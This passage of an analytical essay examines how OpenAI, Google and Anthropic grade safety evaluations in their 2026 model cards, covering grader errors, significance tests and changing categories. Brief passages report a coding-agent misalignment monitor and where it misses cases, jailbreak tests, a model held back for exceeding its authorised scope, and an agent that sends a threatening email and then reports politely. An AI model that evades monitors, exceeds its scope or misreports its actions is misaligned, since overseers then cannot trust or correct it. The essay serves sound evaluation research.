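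The gap may have arisen because GPT-5.5 translated texts that GPT-5.4 had refused. A refusal passes not_unsafe even when the request was harmless, so a grader that wrongly flags translations would penalise the more helpful model. Reading both models' responses to the same requests would show whether this happened.

The extremism score fell from 1.000 to 0.925, the same amount as the hate score, but has no footnote. OpenAI says only that most of the declines were not statistically significant. It may also have investigated the extremism score, but its published explanation covers only the hate score, which turned out to be too low. A developer that investigates only bad scores will find the grader's false alarms but overlook the violations it misses, because missed violations raise the score.

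Keeping the original number was better than quietly replacing it, but anyone who copies the table without the footnote will repeat the error. OpenAI could have had reviewers label every translation in the set for all four models in the table, then published the original and corrected scores side by side. It dealt more firmly with other grading problems: by April it had suspended, pending improvements, two tests of whether a model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing. One needed more reliable grading of answers, and in the other the monitor and the answer grader did not match.

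### GPT-5.5 Instant: new categories and two significant falls

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) followed in May, for a model that answers without long reasoning. OpenAI renamed the "violence" category "gore" without changing the test, because the category covers only graphic content and a separate one covers help with violent acts. It also merged "harassment" into "hate" because the two overlapped.

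Merging two categories can change a score even if the model and grader stay the same. In April, GPT-5.5 scored 0.822 on harassment and 0.868 on hate. Pooling the two sets would give a score between those, so comparing the new "hate" score with the old one would show a decline caused only by the merger.

OpenAI's comparison with GPT-5.3 Instant, the previous production model, avoids this problem by giving both models' scores in the new categories:

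| not_unsafe | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | Significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.925 | 0.934 | No |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.927 | 0.957 | No |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.943 | No |
| Hate | 0.904 | 0.827 | No |
| Self-harm | 0.884 | 0.878 | No |
| Gore | 0.867 | 0.703 | Yes |
| Sexual content | 0.857 | 0.806 | Yes |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.845 | 0.810 | No |

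OpenAI used an exact paired McNemar test to decide which changes were significant. The test suits this comparison because both models respond to the same conversations. It uses only the conversations where one model passed and the other failed. If the models were equally safe, each would be equally likely to be the one that passed.

Let *m* be the number of conversations that only the new model fails and *k* the number that only the old model fails. If *m* is larger than *k*, the *p*-value is

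$$p = \frac{2}{2^{m+k}}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{m+k}{i}$$

This is the chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, if the models were equally safe. "Exact" means the calculation uses the coin-toss probabilities directly instead of the common large-sample approximation.

Two invented comparisons on 60 conversations show why the pairs matter:

| | Comparison 1 | Comparison 2 |
|---|---|---|
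| Both models pass | 41 | 34 |
| Only the new model fails | 11 | 18 |
| Only the old model fails | 1 | 8 |
| Both models fail | 7 | 0 |
| Old model's score | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| New model's score | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| *p*-value | 0.006 | 0.076 |

The scores are identical in both comparisons, but only the first is significant at the usual 5% level. In the second, the new model also did better on eight conversations, which makes it more plausible that the verdicts were shifting at random. This helps explain how OpenAI could find a 5.1-point fall in sexual content significant but not a 7.7-point fall in hate. Significance also depends on the number of conversations in each category.

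When a test set is small, the table can label a serious increase in violations "not significant". GPT-5.3 Instant passed every extremism conversation, so *k* is zero and *p* is 2 divided by 2<sup>*m*</sup>. Five failures by the new model would give a *p*-value of 0.063, and six would give 0.031. If the set has 53 conversations and OpenAI used a 5% level, the violation rate could rise from zero to 9% without counting as significant.

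The opposite error is also possible, because eight independent tests at the 5% level have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one significant result when nothing has changed.

The test also doesn't account for grader errors. If GPT-5.5 Instant had translated many texts that GPT-5.3 Instant refused, a grader that wrongly flags translations could have produced a significant fall with no change in safety. Only human labels on the conversations counted in *m* and *k* would show whether the two models really differed. Reviewers would have few conversations to read, because the test uses no others.

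OpenAI released the model anyway. It cites an additional system-level safeguard meant to stop graphic erotic material from reaching users, and it restricts both sexual content and gore for users it believes may be under 18. It cites no extra safeguard against gore for adults. OpenAI runs the benchmark without system-level safeguards, so the 0.806 for sexual content is a score for the model alone. Measuring what adults would see would require grading the responses that get past the safeguard.

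In simulated conversations, the score for emotional reliance, one of OpenAI's mental-health categories, fell from 0.995 to 0.963, which was not significant. OpenAI also checked early online use for these categories and found no increase in undesirable responses. It plans to look into why the tests and the online results differed.

GPT-5.5 Instant also did worse than its predecessor in a test of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. OpenAI calls these results "directional rather than definitive". A model passes only if it resists every attempt an attacker makes, so it fails if the grader wrongly flags even one harmless response. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, each independently, a perfectly safe model would fail about 39% of the time against an attacker with 50 attempts. OpenAI acknowledges that both the model and the grader have to be robust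 when an attacker makes many attempts.

### GPT-5.6: comparing scores from different dates

In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. The card warns that "policies, graders, datasets, and other measurement details evolve over time", so readers should generally not compare scores in the table with those published elsewhere.

Re-running older models is the usual answer to this problem, because the grader and the policy are then the same for every model. But OpenAI probably didn't re-run all the older models in July. All 24 scores for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 match April's to three decimal places, while seven of GPT-5.5's eight scores changed:

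| not_unsafe | GPT-5.4, April and July | GPT-5.5, April | GPT-5.5, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.971 | 0.979 | 0.940 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.987 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| Hate | 0.943 | 0.868 | 1.000 |
| Self-harm | 0.987 | 0.959 | 0.917 |
| Gore (called violence in April) | 0.831 | 0.846 | 0.800 |
| Sexual content | 0.933 | 0.925 | 0.944 |
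| Sexual content involving minors | 0.966 | 0.941 | 0.938 |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 swapped order in four of the eight categories. If OpenAI copied the older figures into the July table, its warning about changing policies and graders also applies to comparisons within that table.

The hate row is especially hard to interpret. OpenAI says it now includes harassment, but the scores for the three oldest models are the same as their hate scores from before the merger. Either OpenAI carried over figures for a narrower category, or the merged test still uses only the old hate conversations. OpenAI also does not explain GPT-5.5's rise to 1.000. It could have corrected the grader's handling of translations, removed the conversations involving translations, or tested a later version of the model.

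Scores are also harder to compare when two versions of a model share a name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a supplementary card from August, introduced a new GPT-5.6 Sol for ordinary ChatGPT conversations, while other products kept July's model of the same name. The card distinguishes the two by month. Without such a label, a changed score could come from the model, the grader or the test. If OpenAI has stored April's responses, it could grade them again with the July grader, as in the four-way comparison of old and new graders and labels.

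Even a complete re-run would not make the comparison entirely fair. As with the 2025 mental-health tests, the choice of conversations puts existing models at a disadvantage. In September, OpenAI likewise said it expected earlier models to do worse on a jailbreak test because the prompts had been designed to defeat them. A re-run also would not correct the grader's mistakes, which may be more common with one model's way of answering than with another's.

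OpenAI handled a scoring change more thoroughly in HealthBench, a rubric-graded test of health advice. Long answers have more chances to meet the rubric's criteria, so in April OpenAI introduced a length penalty and recalculated the scores of earlier models. Of the five models it compared, GPT-5.1 had the highest score before the penalty (64.2) and the lowest after it (50.9). The new model, GPT-5.5, scored 5.6 points higher than GPT-5.1 with the penalty applied to both, but would have appeared 7.7 points worse if OpenAI had penalized only GPT-5.5.

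The July card also reports new traffic estimates. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the final responses in GPT-5.5 conversations and estimated that 8.6 in every 100,000 responses would count as harassment. April's estimate for GPT-5.5 was 56 in 100,000. OpenAI found no significant difference in harassment when it ran both models through the July procedure, so most of the 85% drop between the two estimates probably comes from the changed procedure.

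OpenAI could not check its April forecasts for GPT-5.5 against real traffic either, because it had since changed the measurement procedure too much. It says it will prioritize such checks in future cards. OpenAI could have done the check by keeping a copy of the April grader and running it on a sample of the later traffic.

At rates this low, false alarms can again outnumber real violations. A grader with 99.99% specificity would still raise about 10 false alarms per 100,000 responses, more than the 8.6 violations that OpenAI estimated. OpenAI acknowledges that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. Comparing two models helps if the grader raises false alarms equally often on both.

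OpenAI tested for significant changes on representative traffic with Fisher's exact test, which compares two rates without matching individual conversations. It used a 10% significance level and did not correct for testing several categories. Disallowed sexual content rose significantly, from 0.05% to 0.07%, and disallowed mental-health responses fell significantly, from 0.03% to 0.02%. On the Production Benchmarks, however, Sol scored slightly better than GPT-5.5 on sexual content (0.948 versus 0.944), so a model can improve on the difficult cases its developer has collected and still get worse in ordinary use.

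OpenAI judged the increase acceptable because the rate remained low and Sol met its "safety bar" for sexual content. It also acknowledged that the models' performance was generally similar except on gore. GPT-5.5 scored 0.800 on gore in July, compared with 0.708 for Sol, 0.600 for Terra and 0.585 for Luna. If the set has 65 conversations, Luna failed 27 and GPT-5.5 failed 13. OpenAI again cited its protections for users under 18 and released all three models.

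### GPT-6 Astra and later cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) replaces not_unsafe with a "safe completion rate", which covers the model's actions as well as its responses. If a model sends a threatening email and then gives the user a polite summary, a grader that reads only the summary would pass it, while one that also checks the action should fail it. The new name helps signal that the scores may not continue the old series. OpenAI also repeats July's warning about comparing scores between cards.

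The card includes both results on harmful requests and a measure of over-refusal. OpenAI reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and the GPT-5.6 models while also being more helpful with legitimate ones. Having both measures would help in a case like GPT-5.5's translations, because a model that refused every translation would look safe on harmful requests, but the over-refusal measure would show that it was unhelpful. A grader that misunderstands the policy could still get both measures wrong.

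OpenAI added tests for users under 18, for whom its policies are stricter on topics such as eating disorders and romantic roleplay. The same response can therefore comply with policy for an adult but violate it for a teenager, so a grader needs separate reference labels for each age group. OpenAI ran these tests with its under-18 protections in place but ran the main benchmark without system-level safeguards, so the two sets of scores measure different things.

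OpenAI says that Astra performed as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol across all the safety evaluations. It later corrected Astra's HealthBench scores because it had set up the test incorrectly. It also updated some of its alignment evaluations, which test whether the model respects restrictions and behaves honestly, and published Astra's results on the new versions. Results for the same model before and after a change make it easier to tell how much the change affected the scores.

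Human re-labelling has to fit into a short release cycle. OpenAI published the Astra card in September, then added an appendix on two more models on 22 September. Its *Safety* page lists an update for those models on 7 October and a card for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. The Terra card, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), keeps the evaluations with challenging prompts and includes a section on another test, MentalHealthBench. A developer that publishes this often could keep one pool of human labels for the current policy and add responses from each new model, instead of starting again for every card.

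### A published check against human labels

The GPT-5.5 card includes one check of a different automated grader against human labels. OpenAI uses a monitor to look for misaligned behaviour by coding agents, such as ignoring a user's restrictions, and to rate its severity from 0 to 4. Staff had labelled 21 real internal transcripts as severity 3. OpenAI ran the monitor ten times on each and reports that it rated them 3 or higher 97.6% of the time, a measure called recall or sensitivity.

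The monitor judged each of the 21 transcripts ten times, so 97.6% corresponds to 205 of 210 verdicts. These verdicts are not independent, because repeated verdicts on one transcript show how consistently the monitor judges it but give little evidence of how it would judge another. If all 210 were independent, they would support a recall of at least 95% with 95% confidence. The five misses might come from one transcript that the monitor missed half the time, or from five transcripts that it missed once each.

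Twenty-one cases support only a weak claim. By the earlier sensitivity calculation, the lower bound would be about 87% even if the monitor had caught all 21 on every run, and about 79% if it had missed one.

Even these bounds hold only if the transcripts are a fair sample of severe misbehaviour. OpenAI's reviewers mainly read transcripts that the monitor has already rated 3 or 4. If the 21 transcripts came from that process, they would leave out the kinds of misbehaviour that the monitor tends to miss, and the monitor's real recall could be lower. OpenAI's results on two artificial test sets were higher still, at 99.1% and 100%, but planted misbehaviour may be easier to recognise than real misbehaviour.

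Recall was much lower on less clear cases. For 63 transcripts that staff considered borderline severity 3, the monitor gave a rating of 3 or higher 69% of the time. It rated them at least 2 in 98.2% of runs, so it usually detected a problem but often rated it too low for the reviewers' usual queue.

OpenAI also tested how the monitor rates behaviour that its prompt doesn't describe. It labelled each example with the correct category, removed that category from the prompt, and ran the monitor again. The monitor still gave 95% of the severity 3 examples a rating of 2 or higher, but gave fewer than half of them a 3. OpenAI says it is developing further stages to pick out unusual cases with lower ratings.

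This experiment is useful for policy revisions because a grader that has not yet received a new clause is much like the monitor with a category removed. OpenAI could test its content graders by deleting one clause at a time, as *LPG* did.

In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI uses GPT-4o to rate whether responses contain harmful stereotypes when a user's name suggests a man or a woman. OpenAI says earlier work found GPT-4o's ratings consistent with human ratings, but the card gives no agreement figure, and that consistency may not hold for responses written by newer models.

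### What the scores leave out

In the sections that report disallowed-content scores, the four main cards do not report how often the graders agreed with human reviewers, or the graders' kappa, sensitivity or specificity. They also do not state an agreement threshold, how many responses people labelled, or which versions of the grader and policy produced each result. OpenAI may have this information internally.

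Even an excellent score is ambiguous without the grader's error rates. GPT-5.5's April score of 0.979 for violent illicit behaviour means the grader flagged 2.1% of its responses. The grader in the earlier example, with a specificity of 97.9%, would flag the same share even if there were no violations.

Measuring the grader's sensitivity and specificity in each category, using the new model's responses and the current policy, would reduce this uncertainty the most. For a category with 53 or 65 conversations, reviewers could label every response from both the old and the new model in a day or two, but they would need more examples of violations to measure sensitivity with any precision.

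### How far the scores decide a release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes safety measures for three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model has to pass a safety review before it can move to the next stage. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which covers the most severe risks, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

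Test scores are only part of what the reviewers consider. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group reads one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and recommends whether to deploy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists outside research, expert advice and monitoring after release among the other sources for the company's risk assessments.

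These procedures allow OpenAI to release a model whose content scores have fallen, as it did with GPT-5.5 Instant. That can be reasonable, because a fall in the gore score matters less than an equal fall in resistance to requests for weapons, and a safeguard outside the model may block most of the harm. But OpenAI does not publish a number for its safety bar in the sections that mention it, so an outsider can't tell how much further the gore score could have fallen before OpenAI stopped the release.

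Other tests can more directly affect whether OpenAI deploys a model. Astra had to pass what OpenAI calls blocking alignment evaluations before employees could use it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) attributes that decision to tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

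A grader's accuracy matters in either kind of review. If a score can block a model automatically, false alarms can hold up a safe one. If people weigh the score with other evidence, they may notice an error, as OpenAI did with the translations, but they are more likely to look for one when the score is unexpectedly low. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before frontier training runs continue. Similar documentation for a release could include the grader's error rates under the current policy, so reviewers would see them whether the score had risen or fallen.

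## Google's and Anthropic's release evaluations

Google publishes the automated safety scores of its Gemini models as changes from an earlier model, without the underlying violation rates. Anthropic publishes rates for its Claude models. Both companies have altered their tests between releases so, as with OpenAI's cards, outsiders have trouble telling how much of a change in results comes from the model.

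### Google's development scores

Google's first Gemini report, which HackerNoon republished, separates development evaluations from assurance evaluations. Google uses development evaluations, which the Gemini team designs or takes from academic benchmarks, to improve a model throughout training. Assurance evaluations are for governance and review.

The table of automated safety scores in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) contains results from the development phase. If the team used these same tests to improve the model, the scores may make it look safer than it is, much as Netflix's revised explanations could pass the grader while keeping their flaws.

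The card has less detail on launch criteria. Google says the model met the required launch thresholds for child safety, which expert teams developed, but does not give their values. For its content policies generally, Google reports only that safety was similar to Gemini 3.0 Pro's. Both statements appear under human red teaming, in which specialists outside the development team try to provoke violations by hand. The specialists share only high-level findings with the developers, which makes it harder to train the model on the test.

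### Gemini 2.5 Flash and the false-positive explanation

In a 2025 technical report, Google said that Gemini 2.5 Flash did 4.1% worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash on text safety and 9.6% worse on image-to-text safety, which covers written answers to prompts containing images. Google attributed some of the decline to false positives.

False positives can explain a fall only if the new model triggers more of them than the old one did. If the grader's error rates are the same for both models, those errors make a regression look smaller than it is. With the grader from the earlier example, which has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 97.9%, the reported difference between the models' violation rates would be 0.579 times the true difference. A reported rise of 9.6 percentage points would then mean a true rise of almost 17 points.

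Google's explanation therefore implies that its grader misjudged the new model's compliant responses more often than the old model's. That could easily happen if Gemini 2.5 Flash answered borderline requests that its predecessor had refused, as may have happened with GPT-5.5's translations. In both cases, humans would need to label responses from the old and new models to test the explanation.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro's small changes

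The changes for Gemini 3.1 Pro are much smaller:

| Automated test | Change from Gemini 3.0 Pro |
|---|---|
| Text safety | +0.10% (non-egregious) |
| Multilingual safety | +0.11% (non-egregious) |
| Image-to-text safety | −0.33% |
| Tone of refusals | +0.02% |
| Unjustified refusals | −0.08% |

The numbers alone don't make clear which of these changes are improvements. Google describes the figures as changes in performance, which would make +0.10% an improvement, but the label "non-egregious" makes more sense if the figure is an increase in violations. The second reading also fits better with Google's conclusion that the new model is safer overall, because the largest safety change would then be an improvement. Google marks improvements in green and regressions in red, so a copy of the table without colours doesn't show which is which.

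The card gives changes in percentage points but not the underlying rates, so a rise of 0.1 points could mean that violations doubled, from 0.1% to 0.2%, or that they grew by only 2%, from 5.0% to 5.1%. It also omits the number of prompts and the margin of error. If about 1% of each model's responses were violations and Google used separate prompts for each model, it would need about 76,000 responses per model for a change of 0.10 points to reach the usual 5% significance level. Using the same prompts for both models could reduce that number considerably.

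Google warns that it has refined its graders to reduce false positives and negatives and has updated its prompts, so the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. OpenAI attached a similar warning to its 2026 cards. The comparison with Gemini 3.0 Pro can still be fair, provided Google ran both models through the improved tests, as it presumably did. But a reader can't add up the changes from successive cards. In this invented example, the grader changes after the release of model B:

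| Violation rate | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Model B | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| Model C | not tested | 5.8% |

Model B's card would report a 1.0-point improvement over A, and C's card would report a 0.2-point improvement over B. Anyone adding these would conclude that C was 1.2 points better than A, although the new grader scores C 0.3 points worse than A.

Some of the text around Google's table seems to come from older cards. One footnote gives Gemini 2.5 Pro as the baseline, and another refers to the card for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The comparability warning may be left over too, in which case it is weak evidence that the tests changed between the two Gemini 3 models. Google refers readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) for its safety policies and evaluation approach. This suggests that the written policies stayed the same. A dated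 list of changes to the policies, graders and prompts would show what changed between the two models.

### What Google's manual review can find

Google expects its automated results to vary, so people review flagged content for egregious or dangerous material. Google DeepMind reports that the losses were "overwhelmingly either a) false positives or b) not egregious". That description would fit a review of 100 flagged responses that found 90 grader mistakes and 10 mild violations, in which case the grader would need recalibrating. It would also fit a review that found 10 mistakes and 90 mild violations, in which case the grader would be working well and the model would often be breaking the policy.

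Google reports its review results only for losses, so they give no information about violations the grader missed. The same is true of OpenAI's footnote on translations.

Google handles thresholds more cautiously in its tests for severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks, by setting an alert threshold below the level of capability it considers critical. Gemini 3 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyber, so Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro further and concluded that it remained below the critical level. A threshold for a grader's agreement with human reviewers could work the same way, with a fall below 95%, say, triggering extra human labelling well before the grader became too inaccurate to use.

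When Google published its Gemini 2.5 Pro model card in 2025, the AI governance expert Kevin Bankston told Fortune that the card's lateness and missing safety results suggested Google had released the model before finishing its tests. He said Google might instead have finished the tests and be withholding the results until the model left preview.

### Anthropic's changing tests

Anthropic tests its models on violative requests, which ask for something its policy forbids, and on benign requests, which a model should not refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 includes both tests. The *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Opus 4.6, adds harder versions of each because the older measures were nearing saturation. Anthropic also kept the standard tests, which is a good way to change an evaluation because the old series continues and readers can see both sets of results for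 the same model.

Anthropic ran most of these evaluations itself. Crowd workers help with safety evaluation and adversarial testing, but they may write prompts or rate responses without checking an automated grader's verdicts. Results in the Opus 4.6 card are for the released version unless otherwise noted, which avoids the confusion OpenAI caused by naming two models GPT-5.6 Sol.

The categories changed again with Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 8*, an online summary of the appendix to the model's system card, reports that Anthropic added a category for illegal and controlled substances, split suicide and self-harm from disordered eating, and merged child grooming with sexualisation. Mythos Preview gave a harmless response to 97.84% of violative requests, compared with 99.2% for Opus 4.6.

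The new category could account for part of that drop if Anthropic did not recalculate the figure for Opus 4.6. If there were 12 equally weighted categories and Mythos Preview matched the older model's 99.2% on 11 of them, it would have to score about 83% on the new one, controlled substances, to produce the whole drop. Splitting and merging categories can also change an equally weighted average, because a split category counts twice and a merged pair counts once. Comparing scores for only the unchanged categories would be safer.

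A score can also depend on which version of the product Anthropic tests. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided facilitating harm in 97.98% of single-message harmful requests through the programming interface, and in 99.17% on the claude.ai website. The model had become worse in some mental-health conversations, mainly when it ran without a system prompt (a developer's instructions placed before the conversation). Anthropic reduced those problems on its website by strengthening the system prompt. The website score is therefore a poor guide to how the model behaves in other companies' products, which may use different instructions.

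In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi notes that some safeguards scores slipped in a later card, and he suspects that the rubric, rather than the model, is often wrong. That is plausible, given the translation error in GPT-5.5's hate score.

### Rewritten release thresholds

Anthropic has also changed rules at a higher level than individual tests. In the Opus 4.8 card, it rewrites one of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The old threshold covered a model that could help threat actors make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. The new one covers a model that could replace expertise otherwise available only from a few world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new threshold looks higher, because a model could help an attacker without replacing a leading specialist. Opus 4.8 does not reach the new threshold, but only an assessment under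 the old wording could show whether it would have reached the old one.

An automated threshold can also stop being informative even if its wording doesn't change. Anthropic could easily rule out a higher level of risk from automated AI research when a model scored below certain benchmark thresholds, but it found that Opus 4.6 had roughly reached them. Anthropic then relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed the model could fully automate an entry-level research job at the company with current or near-future tools. Relying on human judgment was reasonable, but a staff survey is harder for outsiders to check than a benchmark score.

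### Claude models grading Claude models

For Opus 4.8, Anthropic ran about 2,600 automated audit sessions, in which one model tried to provoke bad behaviour and another scored the result. Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual safety training filled these roles. Opus 4.7 also summarised training transcripts so that Anthropic could screen them for concerning behaviour.

A published criticism of the card is that these evaluators come largely from one model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critic concludes that some of Anthropic's verdicts are more confident than its methods justify, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

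The size of the problem depends on how far the graders make the same mistakes. Suppose two graders each miss 20% of violations:

| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Violations that both miss | 4% | 20% |
| Agreement between the graders on violations | 68% | 100% |

A second grader catches most of what the first one misses if their errors are independent, but adds nothing if their errors are identical, even though the two then agree perfectly. High agreement between related graders can therefore mean either that both are accurate or that both make the same mistakes. Agreement with human experts is not ambiguous in this way unless the experts share the same blind spot.

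Anthropic had some outside evidence, because the UK AI Security Institute and a company called Andon Labs also tested Opus 4.8. The cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 include evaluations of self-preference, the tendency of a model to favour itself. But a grader without that tendency can still miss the same kinds of harm that related models miss. Anthropic also has practical reasons to use a Claude grader. It may be among the most capable models available, and sending confidential transcripts to a competitor would be awkward. Human labels on a sample would address the objection to a Claude grader without requiring another company's model.

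In its later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The change was not a reply to the criticism of its graders, and it does not show that the graders had missed anything.

### Anthropic's advice on graders

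Anthropic's own advice supports the critic. *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, which Anthropic wrote for a $5 million research grant programme, lists "Circular AI-as-judge", a model grading itself or related models, among common faults. It advises researchers to calibrate graders against human expert labels, report the agreement, consider using a grader model other than those being tested, and read a sample of transcripts themselves. It sets no minimum level of agreement.

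The guidance suggests using at least 100 test items for complex conversations and 1,000 for single-message tests. Those numbers are for measuring the model and may be too small for validating the grader. If 2% of 1,000 responses were violations, there would be only 20 violations to test the grader on, about as many as OpenAI had for its monitor.

Anthropic also suggests breaking a broad judgment into several pass-or-fail questions, which would make policy revisions less work. For a conversation about self-harm, one question might be whether the response describes a method, and another whether it directs the user to human help. If the developer changed its rule on when to mention a crisis line, reviewers would need to redo only the answers to the second question, and the developer could measure agreement on it separately.

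In November 2026 Anthropic gave similar advice for safety tests in general. Its *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that calling a model safer than its predecessor means only that it scored better on tests someone built. According to Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic's three priorities are to define what a test should measure before running it, to validate AI graders against human judgment and to report statistical uncertainty. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, reports that Anthropic also warns of graders that favor long answers or models from the grader's own company. A grader may also pass a harmful response because the response contains a warning, much like the preference for apologies that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant measured.

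Anthropic recommends testing whole conversations, with one model playing the user and adapting to the answers. A model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. This is closer to real misuse than a single question, but it makes the grader harder to validate. As in OpenAI's jailbreak test, one false alarm from the grader can fail a safe model. Two models would also receive different follow-up questions, so a developer couldn't pair their responses as OpenAI does in its McNemar tests. Conversations that people labelled for an old model might not resemble the ones a new model produces.

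Kumari also mentions TASTE, an Anthropic benchmark on which a model agreed with experienced researchers in 60% of cases. The benchmark covers judgments of AI safety research proposals, so the figure doesn't show how well a grader applies a content policy.

### What outsiders can verify

Anthropic publishes rates, so readers can calculate relative changes. Mythos Preview's score fell by 1.4 points, which means the share of responses that were not harmless nearly tripled, from about 0.8% to 2.2%. Google's card reports a change of 0.10 points without a baseline, so readers cannot make the same calculation. Google does describe what its manual review of flagged responses found, which helps a little in judging its grader.

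To check a grader, an outsider would need the responses and the policy, and preferably the grading prompt, not just a rate or a difference. Anthropic published the grading prompt for one capability test in the appendix to its Opus 4.5 card, but publishing a safety grader's prompt could help people evade it. The card also has a dated changelog, and one entry explains that Anthropic had replaced results from the wrong test set. Similar entries for safety graders would let readers tell a corrected grade from a change in the model.

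If a company gives them enough access, outside evaluators can examine material it won't publish. Writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied entirely on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto their review. They say Anthropic redacted nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. Reading a company's report is still a much weaker check than regrading the underlying responses.

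The terms have since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic can no longer veto METR's findings. Anthropic can still redact narrow categories of information agreed in advance, and METR can object publicly if it thinks the redactions are excessive.

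Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Google and Anthropic have signed a voluntary pledge to use an outside auditor or evaluator. Huo also reports doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science. The pledge could still be useful for content graders, because an evaluator with access could measure and publish a grader's error rates in each category while keeping the harmful prompts private.
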